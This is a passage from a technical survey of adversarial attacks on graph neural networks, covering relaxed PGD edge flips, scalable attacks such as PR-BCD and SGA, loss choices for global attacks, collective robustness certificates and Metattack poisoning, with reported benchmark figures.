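Suppose a gradient step produces the values (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) for three possible flips, and the budget is one flip. The total of 1.8 exceeds the budget by 0.8, so the projection subtracts 0.8/3 ≈ 0.267 from each value, leaving about (0.633, 0.333, 0.033). A fourth flip with a value of 0.1 would have dropped to 0 without changing the other three results.

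The attack finds μ by bisection because, with millions of flips, it isn't obvious in advance which values will end up at 0 or 1. In the example, μ must lie between −0.7 and 0.9. The midpoint, 0.1, gives a total of 1.5, which is too high, so μ must be larger. The next midpoint, 0.5, gives a total of 0.5, so μ must be smaller. The next, 0.3, gives 0.9. Each test halves the interval, so 11 tests find μ to within 0.001.

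Once the budget is full, the projection subtracts the same amount from every flip's value at each step, so a flip keeps its value only while its gradient keeps pushing it up. PGD can therefore drop a flip that looked good early on, whereas a greedy attack rarely reverses a flip once it has made it.

The final draws sample each flip independently, so the number of flips can differ from the budget. A draw from (0.633, 0.333, 0.033) contains exactly one flip 53% of the time. About 24% of draws contain no flips and leave the budget unused, and about 23% contain two or three and exceed it. With a larger budget, up to about half of the draws can exceed it, because the expected number of flips equals the budget. Even then, the chance that all 20 draws exceed it is only about one in a million.

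### The results in 2019

Xu and colleagues attacked a trained GCN on Cora and Citeseer and did not retrain it afterwards. The attacker could change 5% of the edges. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test nodes that the model misclassified, averaged over five splits of the data. DICE is a simple baseline that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. The greedy attack flips edges one by one according to their gradients.

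| Attack | Cora: error | Citeseer: error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD with Carlini-Wagner margin | 27.8% | 37.1% |

On Cora, PGD added 9.8 percentage points to the error and the greedy attack added 7.0. On Citeseer, PGD added 7.1 or 8.2 points, depending on the loss, and the greedy attack added 5.7. DICE added less than one point on either dataset, so the damage depends on which edges are changed. Larger budgets brought diminishing returns. On Cora, PGD with cross-entropy raised the error to 32.7% with a budget of 10% of the edges and to 40.2% with 20%.

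At the time, this was strong evidence against the claim that gradients do not suit graphs. It is weaker evidence that PGD is better than a greedy search. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, compared the two on Cora ML with several losses, changing 10% of the edges. With cross-entropy, PGD was again slightly stronger, cutting a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 72.0%, while a greedy gradient attack cut it to 73.6%. With the tanh-margin, a loss better suited to attacking many nodes at once, PGD cut accuracy to 66.2% and the greedy attack to 65.3%. Changing the loss therefore affected accuracy several times more than changing the optimiser did.

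PGD did have an advantage over the greedy attack when the altered graphs were tested on other models, with each attack using its best loss. On a GCN that first replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, accuracy was 71.9% after PGD and 75.1% after the greedy attack. On PPRGo, a GNN designed for very large graphs, the figures were 70.4% and 72.4%.

### What the final rounding can lose

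The relaxed problem includes every graph the attacker could submit, plus the fractional graphs in between. Its best solution is therefore at least as damaging as the best real graph, but the attacker may be unable to turn it into a real graph that does as much damage.

Take two nodes with no neighbours, each carrying a signal of +1. The attacker can link each one to a different hostile node that carries −3, but has a budget of only one edge. As in the earlier example, the model averages the signals, and the average is the margin. An edge of weight w gives a margin of

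$$m(w) = \frac{1 - 3w}{1 + w}$$

If each node gets half an edge, both margins are −1/3 and the model misclassifies both nodes. No real graph within the budget makes it misclassify more than one. Half of the random draws from (0.5, 0.5) contain one edge. The rest contain either no edges or two edges, and two exceeds the budget.

The expected size of this loss depends on curvature. PGD raises the loss at the fractional graph s, but the attacker ends up with a random graph u whose average is s. If H is the matrix of second derivatives at s, then to second order

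$$\mathbb{E}[L(u)] - L(s) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_p H_{pp}\, s_p (1 - s_p)$$

The interaction terms between different flips drop out because the draws are independent. Only the curvature along each flip remains, with a weight that is largest at s = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Rounding therefore changes the loss little if PGD ends with nearly all its values close to 0 or 1.

The error from the relaxation can be much larger if PGD spreads the budget over many flips. On Cora, a budget of 271 flips could end up as 2,710 flips with a value of 0.1 each. Each draw would then pick about a tenth of them at random, and two draws would share only about 27 flips. Keeping the best of 20 draws removes some of this error. Geisler and colleagues also add a non-random candidate, made up of the Δ flips with the largest values. In the example with three flips, this candidate contains only the first flip, a result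 that a random draw gives just 41% of the time. They recommend that attackers monitor the relaxation error.

Relaxation also doesn't help find two flips that work only together. In the ReLU example from the previous section, each flip has a gradient of −0.4 at the clean graph. A PGD step pushes both values below 0, and the projection returns them to 0, so the attack never leaves the clean graph. If the two values started with a total above 1, each gradient would be +0.6, and PGD would reach the solution with a budget of two flips. Image attackers restart from random points for similar reasons. But a budget of 271 flips spread over all of Cora's node pairs gives each node pair an average value of only 0.00007, so a random start will almost never put enough weight on two flips that work together.

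### Rounding after every step

Rounding is far more damaging if it happens during the search. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) explain why in *Attack by Unlearning*, using a single edge as an example. The edge starts at 0 and a gradient step raises it to 0.2. Rounding returns it to 0, so the next step starts from the same place. If the gradient stays the same, the edge is still at 0 after a hundred rounded steps, whereas three steps without rounding would raise it to 0.6, which rounds to 1.

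Their own attack adds new nodes to a training graph and later asks the model's owner to delete them, so that the deletion procedure damages the model. To choose the new nodes' edges, they store an unrestricted number for each possible edge and pass it through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Small updates accumulate in the stored numbers. The attack selects edges only at the end, when it keeps the highest-scoring edges of each new node, up to its budget.

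The 2019 attack by Xu and colleagues enforces the budget after every step but leaves the values fractional until the end, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe standard PGD as rounding at every step. The sigmoid version ignores the budget during the search. If the stored numbers start near 0, every possible edge starts with a weight near 0.5, so a new node on Cora would begin with the equivalent of about 1,350 edges. Its final budget in the experiments was five. The gradients would then be computed on a graph very different from the one the attacker submits.

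### A discrete search that beat relaxed PGD

An experiment in *MUGEN* (Liu, Zhao and Liu, 2026) suggests that the gap between fractional and discrete changes can be large in practice. *MUGEN* alters a dataset before its owner releases it, so that models trained on it perform badly on clean data. The relevant test changed node attributes, not edges, in MUTAG, a set of molecules with about 18 atoms each. Every atom belongs to one of several categories. The budget allowed at most one changed atom for every ten edges, so only a few atoms in each molecule could be changed.

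The relaxed method keeps a probability for each category of each atom, adjusts the probabilities along the gradient, and draws categories from them. In experiments, 49.4% of the updates drawn this way increased the loss they were supposed to lower, making the attack worse.

Their alternative, a hard-coordinate search, stays within the discrete set. It uses the gradient to rank possible category changes and picks at most one operation per molecule. It then calculates the true loss for all of these operations together and for some of the most promising ones separately, and accepts the best result only if it improves the loss. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* applied much the same remedy to sparse changes in images.

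The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when models were trained on the altered molecules. GAT and GIN are two other GNN designs. The last two columns show this drop minus the drop caused by the same number of random changes.

| Model | Hard search | Relaxed PGD | Hard search, beyond random | Relaxed PGD, beyond random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAT | 23.3 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
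| GCN | 20.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GIN | 21.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 25.0 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 11.7 |

The hard search did more damage to all four models, and on GIN the relaxed method was barely better than chance. With only three runs per model, GIN is the only case where the difference between the methods is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The molecules are also tiny, so calculating the true loss takes little compute, and the budget is so small that one badly rounded change matters more. The result is a reason for caution about relaxation on small discrete problems, but it does not show that the same search would beat PGD on the edges of a large graph.

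### From thousands of inputs to billions

Even without any loss from rounding, PGD would run out of memory on large graphs. An attack on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels optimises 150,528 numbers. An attack on edges needs one number for each pair of nodes, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. The table assumes four bytes per number. Products is a network of 2.4 million products, and Papers100M is a citation network of 111 million papers.

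| Input | Numbers to optimise | Memory for one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.6 MB |
| Cora | 3.67 million | 15 MB |
| PubMed | 194 million | 0.8 GB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 14.3 billion | 57 GB |
| Products | 3.0 trillion | 12 TB |
| Papers100M | 6.2 quadrillion | 25 PB |

Cora has about 24 times as many inputs as the photograph, which is manageable, but ogbn-arxiv has about 95,000 times as many. An attack also needs far more memory than a single copy of the matrix, because it has to store gradients and intermediate results. Geisler and colleagues report that attacking PubMed through its full adjacency matrix takes around 20 GB, while the matrix, with each pair stored twice, takes 1.56 GB. At the same ratio, attacking ogbn-arxiv would take about 1.5 TB.

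Graphs normally fit in memory because software stores only the edges that exist. An attacker who wants to add edges can't rely on this, because backpropagation then gives no gradient for the missing edges. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* that the gradient attack by Dai and colleagues could only delete edges when it stored the graph this way.

### PR-BCD: searching a random block at a time

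Geisler and colleagues designed PR-BCD, short for projected randomised block coordinate descent, to avoid storing the full matrix. Optimisation researchers had already used randomised block coordinate descent, which updates a random subset of the variables at a time, on problems with too many variables for a full gradient. The attack combines that idea with the PGD of Xu and colleagues:

1. Draw a block of b node pairs at random and set their flip values to 0, or in practice to a tiny positive number.
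2. Run the GNN on the graph with these fractional flips, and compute the gradient for the b values only.
3. Take a gradient step, then project the values onto the budget in the same way as before.
4. Keep the pairs with positive values and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the values are positive, drop the smallest ones too, so that half of the block is new.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the values in the final block with a shrinking step size.
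6. Go back to the round with the highest loss and convert its values to whole flips, using the Δ largest values and random draws as candidates.

Apart from what the GNN itself uses, memory grows in proportion to the block size b instead of the square of the number of nodes. If each entry takes two 8-byte node numbers and a 4-byte value, a block of one million pairs takes 20 MB. The block normally has to be larger than the budget, because the attack can only flip pairs that are in it.

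On a large graph, the attack never examines most of the pairs. Even if it replaced its whole block of one million pairs in each of 500 rounds, it would examine at most 3.5% of the pairs in ogbn-arxiv. That can still be enough because many flips are nearly interchangeable. For example, an attacker who wants to link a physics paper to a biology paper can choose from thousands of biology papers. In the experiments on small graphs, a wide range of block sizes worked about as well as full PGD. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, where more rounds could compensate for a small block.

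On Cora ML, the researchers could run both PR-BCD and full PGD. They computed the attacks on a GCN with a budget of 10% of the edges, then tested nine models on the altered graphs. The accuracies after the two attacks never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. On the GCN itself, PR-BCD was stronger, reducing accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for PGD. A greedy attack that also works on random blocks reduced it further, to 62.2%. Block sampling therefore seems to lose almost none of the attack's strength on this graph, but projected gradients were not the best way to use the blocks against a plain GCN.

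The savings made much larger experiments possible. On ogbn-arxiv, training a model and attacking it with PR-BCD took less than two minutes. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores the edges. The attack was no longer the main constraint on Products, because training a three-layer GCN alone needs about 30 GB of memory.

For an attack on a single node, PR-BCD samples only node pairs that include the target. On Cora ML, it seemed slightly stronger than Nettack for every model and budget tested, although it relies on gradients. To scale the attack to Papers100M, Geisler and colleagues targeted PPRGo, which gathers information from distant nodes in one step instead of many rounds of message passing. The attack fitted in 11 GB of memory, and each round of the attack took less than ten seconds. With a budget equal to a quarter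 of the target's edges, it succeeded on around 90% of targets.

PR-BCD is not guaranteed to find the best set of edge flips, so a model that withstands it may still fail against a stronger attack. It also needs a model that gradients can pass through, at least approximately.

### Using only the target's neighbourhood

An attacker with a single target can also save memory by ignoring nodes that are too far away to affect the target's prediction. Li and colleagues' Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA) keeps only the subgraph within k edges of the target, where k is the number of rounds of message passing, usually 2. It computes gradients on this subgraph using SGC, a simplified linear GNN. The subgraph gives the same prediction as the full graph, as long as the attack uses each node's degree from the full graph.

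The subgraph alone would offer few edges to add, so SGA also considers outside nodes from the class that the model ranks second for the target. It keeps the Δ nodes whose new edges to the target have the largest gradients. The attack then flips the edge with the largest gradient, recomputes the gradients and repeats. When it connects the target to an outside node, it also adds to the subgraph any of that node's neighbours that are now close enough to affect the target's prediction.

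The savings are large if nodes have few neighbours. PubMed has an average degree of 4.5, so a typical two-step neighbourhood contains about 20 of its 44,324 edges. Li and colleagues report that SGA ran up to 1,976 times as fast as Nettack on PubMed for direct attacks, and up to 5,753 times as fast for attacks through the target's neighbours. But the neighbourhood grows quickly with each extra round of message passing. On Products, Geisler and colleagues found that SGA sometimes needed more than 11 GB of memory with three rounds and typically more than 32 GB with four.

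They also compared the two attacks' success rates against fixed models, with budgets of 25% and 50% of the target's degree:

| Graph and model | PR-BCD, 25% | SGA, 25% | PR-BCD, 50% | SGA, 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora ML, GCN | 38% | 36% | 65% | 51% |
| Cora ML, SGC | 45% | 37% | 57% | 43% |
| ogbn-arxiv, GCN | 92% | 58% | 100% | 90% |
| ogbn-arxiv, SGC | 91% | 83% | 97% | 94% |

PR-BCD attacks each model directly, whereas SGA always computes its flips on a surrogate model, SGC. This explains much of the gap on ogbn-arxiv. With the smaller budget, SGA was 34 percentage points behind PR-BCD on the GCN but only 8 behind on SGC, where the surrogate was also the target. On Cora ML with the larger budget, it was 14 points behind on both, so the surrogate can't be the whole reason. Geisler and colleagues suspect that limiting the flips to a subgraph also weakens SGA.

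### Sampling a real graph without losing the updates

*Everything Perturbed All at Once* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies relaxation to poisoning. Its Differentiable Graph Attack stores an adjustable score for every pair of nodes. In each round, it samples a sparse graph with whole edges from these scores and trains the surrogate model on that graph for one step, which approximates retraining with less compute. It then uses the resulting gradient to adjust the scores.

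The attack rounds only the graph that the model receives. The stored scores stay fractional and keep accumulating small updates, so the attack produces whole edges in every round without the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe. At the end, the attacker draws random sets of flips, favouring pairs whose scores have moved furthest from the original graph, and keeps the most damaging set. The budget is applied only at this step, so a single run can serve many budgets.

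The method did nearly as much damage as earlier poisoning attacks that retrain the surrogate after each flip, while running about 6 times as fast and using about one-eleventh of the GPU memory. But it still stores a score for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. PR-BCD avoids this quadratic growth.

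## What changes when one set of edge flips must fool many connected nodes?

A researcher who attacks 1,000 test images solves 1,000 separate problems. Each image gets its own perturbation, which may be as large as ε whatever happens to the other images. A global attack on a graph has one altered graph A' and one budget Δ for all the nodes together. Written side by side, the two problems are

$$\text{images:}\;\; \sum_i \max_{\delta_i \in S} L\big(f(x_i + \delta_i), y_i\big) \qquad\quad \text{graph:}\;\; \max_{A'} \sum_i L\big(f_i(A', X), y_i\big)$$

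where fᵢ is the prediction for node i and A' stays within Δ flips of A. Because the maximum now stands outside the sum, the attacker has to decide which nodes are worth the budget.

An edge flip changes the scores of every node within message-passing range, sometimes in opposite directions, so the attacker can't change one node's input in isolation. Suppose a red node and a blue node, both correctly classified, share a neighbour h. Linking h to another blue node makes the message from h more blue, which pushes the red node towards an error and the blue node away from one.

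Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Collective Robustness Certificates* that a model that labels every pixel of an image also makes many predictions from one input. Image classification, the task for which researchers developed FGSM and PGD, requires only one. An attack on a single node is close to that task, and Geisler and colleagues note that cross-entropy is often good enough for it. Problems arise when many nodes share the budget.

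### Where cross-entropy spends the budget

In a global attack, the gradient for an edge between u and v adds up contributions from all the attacked nodes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{uv}} = \sum_i \sum_c \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_{i,c}} \cdot \frac{\partial z_{i,c}}{\partial A_{uv}}$$

Here zᵢ,c is node i's score for class c. The second factor depends on the GNN and the graph, and is zero if the edge is too far from node i to affect it. The first factor depends on the loss. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) sum its absolute values over the classes to measure how much each node influences the choice of edges.

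For cross-entropy, the calculation is short. Let q be the probability that the model gives the true class y, and q_c the probability of a wrong class c. The loss is −log q, and the model computes its probabilities from the scores with the softmax function, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = q - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = q_c$$

The wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − q, so the absolute values add up to (1 − q) + (1 − q) = 2(1 − q).

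The attacker can instead maximise −q, the negative-probability loss. Its derivatives are −q(1 − q) for the true class and q·q_c for each wrong class. Their absolute values add up to 2q(1 − q), which is q times the figure for cross-entropy.

| Probability of true class, q | Prediction, if there are two classes | Cross-entropy: 2(1 − q) | Negative probability: 2q(1 − q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | wrong | 1.9 | 0.095 |
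| 0.2 | wrong | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | tie | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | right | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.1 | 0.095 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to nodes that the model already misclassifies. A node at q = 0.05 gets nearly twice the weight of a node on the decision boundary, although lowering its q further gains the attacker nothing. The negative-probability loss instead gives the boundary node about five times the weight of the misclassified one.

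Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, illustrate the waste with two nodes and two classes. The attacker deletes an edge, which lowers one node's q from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves the q of the node at the other end at 0.6. The first node is now misclassified, so the attacker should target the second next. But by the table, cross-entropy gives the first node twice the weight of the second (1.6 against 0.8), so the attacker is likely to keep attacking the first, which lowers its q and increases its weight again. With the negative-probability loss, the second node has the larger weight (0.48 against 0.32).

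The same weighting does little harm on a single image. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient for every pixel is the gradient of the margin multiplied by the same number, −(1 − q). FGSM keeps only the signs, so the size of that number doesn't affect the step. Continuing to perturb an image that the model already misclassifies also doesn't reduce the perturbation budget for other images.

Peng and Xu also measured these gradients on Cora partway through an attack. As the formulas predict, the cross-entropy gradient fell steadily as the probability of the true class rose, while the negative-probability gradient was largest for nodes with intermediate probabilities.

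### Cheapest nodes first

Geisler and colleagues noticed the problem on large graphs, where cross-entropy often rose during an attack while accuracy did not fall. In some runs, accuracy dropped in the first rounds and then recovered almost to its clean level, while the loss kept rising. To see which nodes the flips targeted, they attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed with directed edges, so that each flip affected exactly one node. With cross-entropy as the loss, much of the budget of 1% of the edges went to nodes with a negative margin.

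They then asked what a good loss would look like under two simplifying assumptions: the attacked nodes are too far apart to affect each other, and a node with a larger margin takes more flips to fool. The best plan is then to attack the correctly classified nodes in order, starting with the one that needs the fewest flips. Suppose the attacker can make six flips, and four correctly classified nodes need one, two, three and six flips. Following this plan fools three nodes, while starting with the node that has the largest margin fools only one, and using every flip on nodes that are already misclassified fools none of the four.

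A greedy attacker finds the best plan if its loss has two properties. The loss should give no reward for moving a node that is already misclassified, and it should give more reward for moving a correctly classified node the closer that node is to the boundary. Cross-entropy lacks the first property. The Carlini-Wagner loss, as Xu and colleagues adapted it to graphs, has the first but lacks the second. It rewards moving every correctly classified node equally, so in the worst case the attacker uses the whole budget on confidently classified nodes without fooling any of them.

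The simplest fix is masked cross-entropy, which averages cross-entropy over only the nodes that the model still classifies correctly. It has both properties when there are two classes. It worked very well in a greedy attack but did worse than plain cross-entropy in PGD. The table adds masked cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss to the earlier comparison on Cora ML, where each attack changed 10% of the edges. The figures show how many percentage points a GCN's accuracy fell.

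| Loss | Greedy gradient attack | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 9.1 | 10.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 18.6 | 9.1 |
| Tanh-margin | 17.4 | 16.5 |

Geisler and colleagues trace the difference to PGD's projection, which keeps lowering a flip's value unless the gradient raises it again. Suppose a flip causes its node to be misclassified at any value above 0.5, and its value is now 0.6. The masked loss gives the flip no gradient because the node is already misclassified. If the projection subtracts 0.05 per step, the value falls to 0.45 after three steps, and the model classifies the node correctly again. The gradient then returns and raises the value, so the node keeps moving back and forth across the decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner loss causes the same problem. A greedy attack avoids it by making whole flips and leaving them in place.

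Their solution, the tanh-margin loss, keeps pushing a little beyond the boundary:

$$L = -\tanh(m), \qquad m = z_y - \max_{c \neq y} z_c$$

The margin m is a difference between raw scores. The slope has size 1 − tanh²(m), which is 1 at the boundary, 0.42 at m = ±1 and 0.01 at m = ±3. The gradient therefore still favours keeping the flips that moved a node just across the boundary, but gives little reason to add more for a node that is already far across. Nodes that the model classifies correctly with great confidence also have little influence on which flips are chosen.

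The tanh-margin's relative advantage over cross-entropy was greatest for small budgets. On the same graph, PGD with a budget of 1% of the edges lowered accuracy by 3.0 points using the tanh-margin and 1.2 using cross-entropy. With 25% of the edges, the figures were 29.0 and 20.9. That fits the explanation, since wasted flips matter less when the budget is large. The bias was also weaker with undirected edges and more layers, where one flip affects several nodes and the attacker has less control over which ones.

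Cross-entropy can do more damage than the tanh-margin when an attack is transferred to another model. Geisler and colleagues computed attacks on Cora ML using only the ordinary GCN, then tested the altered graphs on three models with defences that give outlying neighbours less weight. When PGD changed 10% of the edges, cross-entropy did 0.7 to 1.3 points more damage than the tanh-margin on these models, and at 25% it did 3.2 to 4.7 points more. A node that one model barely misclassifies may be classified correctly by another, so some of the effort that cross-entropy puts into already misclassified nodes may help the attack transfer.

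The loss has nevertheless become a common default for global attacks. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses it for PGD, PR-BCD and a greedy attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), Foth, Gosch and colleagues use it against node classifiers in which every node can use information from every other node. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that cross-entropy also wasted the budget in their evolutionary search, so the problem is not limited to gradient-based attacks.

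### GraD and the negative-probability loss

Liu and colleagues derived the negative-probability loss differently. The derivative of log q with respect to q is 1/q, so cross-entropy gives a node with q = 0.1 a weight of 10 and a node with q = 0.4 a weight of 2.5. They cancelled this weight by multiplying each node's loss by its own q, treated as a constant, which leaves only the gradient of q.

The result is called "unweighted", which is true if a node's influence is measured by changes in probability. In terms of the scores, however, that influence still varies as 2q(1 − q), because a given change in the scores barely moves a probability already close to 0 or 1.

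With two classes, the new loss is almost the same as the tanh-margin. The probability of the true class is then

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh(m/2)\big)$$

so minimising q is the same as using the tanh-margin loss with every margin halved. With more classes, they can pick different targets. If a node on Cora has q = 0.5 and the other six classes share the rest equally, the best wrong class has a probability of only 0.083. The negative-probability loss pushes hardest at q = 0.5, although this node is well inside the correct region, whereas the tanh-margin always pushes hardest at the boundary.

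The attack built on this loss, GraD (for "gradient debias"), is otherwise simple, and it alters the graph before the victim's model is trained:

1. Train a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function, on the current graph.
2. Add up the gradients of q over all the unlabelled nodes. The attacker doesn't know their true classes, so the classes that the surrogate predicted on the clean graph stand in for them.
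3. Discard impossible flips, make the one with the largest gradient, and start again.

The strongest competing attack in the main experiments was Meta-Self, an earlier method by Zügner and Günnemann that uses cross-entropy. The table shows a GCN's accuracy after training on graphs with 5% of the edges changed. The last column comes from Peng and Xu, who reran both attacks as baselines for their own, MetaDist.

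| Dataset | Clean | Meta-Self | GraD | GraD's advantage | Advantage in the later comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 81.7% | 75.8% | 71.4% | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | 69.9% | 60.4% | 55.8% | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Cora-ML | 84.0% | 76.2% | 75.0% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| PolBlogs | 95.4% | 75.8% | 69.5% | 6.3 | 3.2 |

The advantage appears on all four datasets in both sets of experiments, although it is small on Cora-ML. When the victim was a GAT or GraphSAGE model, GraD beat the best other attack in seven of eight cases, by 0.2 to 11.0 points. In the eighth, PolBlogs with GraphSAGE, it was 1.9 points behind Meta-Self.

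These comparisons are between whole attacks, so the loss may not explain all of the difference. But the predictions on the altered graphs changed as Liu and colleagues expected. Meta-Self left many nodes classified either very confidently right or very confidently wrong. GraD left fewer nodes at both extremes, which suggests that it moved edge flips from nodes that were already misclassified to nodes that Meta-Self had not attacked.

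### How sharing one graph limits the attacker

Even with a better loss to guide them, attackers still have to divide the budget among the nodes. Robustness certificates can quantify how much this restricts them. A certificate proves that no change within a given budget can alter a prediction. Certificates therefore give an upper bound on the possible damage, while attacks give a lower bound.

Certificates for single nodes already existed. The obvious way to apply them to a global attack is to test each node against the full budget and count those that pass. That treats the nodes like separate images, since it allows the attacker a different altered graph for every node. The true worst case can be much milder:

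$$\max_{A'} \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{node } i \text{ changes}] \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{A'} \mathbf{1}[\text{node } i \text{ changes}]$$

Suppose nine nodes form three groups of three in distant parts of the graph. A change within a group affects all three of its nodes and none in the other groups. The single-node certificate guarantees each prediction against one nearby change but not against two. With a budget of two changes, the separate certificates therefore guarantee none of the nine predictions. But the attacker must put both changes in the same group to threaten any prediction, and can then alter at most three, so at least six are safe. Threatening all nine would take a budget of six, two for each group.

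Dependence between nodes both helps and hinders the attacker here. Within a group it helps, because the changes needed to fool one node fool all three. If the nine nodes were all far apart, two changes could alter only one prediction.

Schuchardt and colleagues turned this reasoning into an optimisation problem. For changes of one type, let pₙ be the smallest number of changes that node n's own certificate can't rule out, b_m the number of changes the attacker makes at node m, and R(n) the set of nodes that can affect n's prediction. With a total budget of r, the number of predictions at risk is at most

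$$\max_{b,\,t}\; \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in R(n)} b_m \ge p_n t_n, \quad \sum_m b_m \le r$$

where tₙ is 1 if node n is at risk and 0 if it isn't. The first condition counts only the changes close enough to matter to node n, and the second makes all the nodes share one budget.

Solving this exactly can take up to 94 hours on Cora, even for small budgets. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow fractional changes and fractional nodes, much as PGD allows fractional flips. Unlike in an attack, the resulting error is on the safe side. The fractional attacker is at least as strong as the real one, so the guarantee still holds. Where they could compute both versions, the gap was only about 4%.

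The average certifiable radius measures the gain from the collective certificate. It is the average of all attack budgets, weighted by the share of nodes whose predictions the certificate guarantees at each budget. On a version of Citeseer with 2,110 nodes, a GCN classified each node by the most common prediction over many randomly altered copies of the graph. Its radius for deleting node attributes rose from 7.18 with separate certificates to 351.73 with the collective one. With another type of single-node certificate, the radius for adding attributes rose from 17.12 to 971.36. On Cora-ML, where the attacker could also delete edges, separate certificates could guarantee half of the predictions against at most 6 attribute deletions, compared with 39 for the collective certificate.

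The roughly fifty-fold increases compare two guarantees, so they don't mean that real attacks need fifty times the budget. They show how much adding up separate worst cases can overstate the damage from one altered graph. The graph's structure matters too. Among Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, separate certificates guaranteed the largest share of nodes on Cora, while the collective certificate guaranteed its largest share on PubMed.

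Most of these results concern attributes, and none of them covers added edges. In a two-layer GNN, an attacker who may add edges can bring any node within range of any other. R(n) then has to include the whole graph, so the first condition counts every change, and the collective certificate becomes no better than the separate ones. Schuchardt and colleagues regard added edges as less relevant in practice, but Nettack, PGD and PR-BCD all rely on being able to add them. The shared budget still limits an attacker who adds edges, because in any one altered graph a flip leaves distant nodes unaffected. The certificate can't make use of this, because which nodes are distant depends on which edges the attacker adds.

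## What changes when the attacked graph is also the training data?

In the transductive setting, a model makes predictions on the same graph it was trained on, so an edge flipped before training changes both the learned weights and the model's input. An attacker who wants to poison an image classifier needs access to the training photographs, which are usually not the ones they want misclassified. By contrast, a spammer who adds fake friendships to disguise an account also poisons the next model trained on that network, perhaps unintentionally.

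An edge added before training can change the scores of nodes it has no path to, because it changes the learned weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w and scores a node as wh, where h is the average feature of the node and its neighbours. The only training node and a test node both have a feature of +1, a label of +1 and no neighbours. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 0.5 on the training node's squared error ½(wh − 1)², which gives w = 0.5h. On the clean graph the training node's h is 1, so w becomes 0.5 and the test node's score is 0.5. If the attacker links the training node to a node with a feature of −1, its h falls to 0, so the weight stays at 0 and the test node's score is 0. If the weight were held fixed, the new edge would not affect the test node's score, and the gradient of that score with respect to the edge would be zero.

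### Differentiating through training

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, built an attack that accounts for this effect across a whole graph at once. Later papers call it Metattack, and Liu and colleagues compared GraD with its main version, Meta-Self. Metattack addresses the nested poisoning problem set out earlier, in which the attacker chooses a graph A' and the model's owner then trains on it. The attacker measures the damage on the unlabelled nodes. As in GraD, the attacker replaces the true classes with pseudo-labels, which are a surrogate's predictions on the clean graph.

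Nobody can retrain a model for every possible A'. But training is itself a series of differentiable steps, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L_train(θₜ, A), and each step depends on the graph. After T steps, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{dA} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

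The first term is the ordinary gradient, with the weights held fixed, and the second is the effect of the graph on the weights. Their sum is the meta-gradient. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5. The name comes from meta-learning, where researchers use the same calculation to tune settings such as the learning rate. Here the graph takes the place of those settings.

The attack then works as follows:

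1. Train a surrogate, the same simplified GCN that GraD uses, on the clean graph to obtain the pseudo-labels.
2. Starting from random weights, train the surrogate on the current graph for 100 steps.
3. Compute the loss on the unlabelled nodes, and backpropagate it through all 100 steps to every entry of the adjacency matrix.
4. Score each pair of nodes by its meta-gradient, with the sign reversed if the pair already has an edge.
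5. Flip the pair with the highest score, skipping flips that would isolate a node or noticeably change the distribution of degrees. Return to step 2 until the budget is spent.

The attack uses fractional edges only to define the gradient and always makes whole flips, so it is greedy and estimates the effect of large steps poorly, for the reasons given earlier. Each flip also requires a round of training, and a budget of 5% of the edges in Cora-ML means 399 flips. Memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limited the attack to graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

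### What Metattack achieved in 2019

The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on graphs with 5% of the edges changed. DICE, the random baseline, had access to every node's true class. The first-order attack drops the second term of the meta-gradient.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
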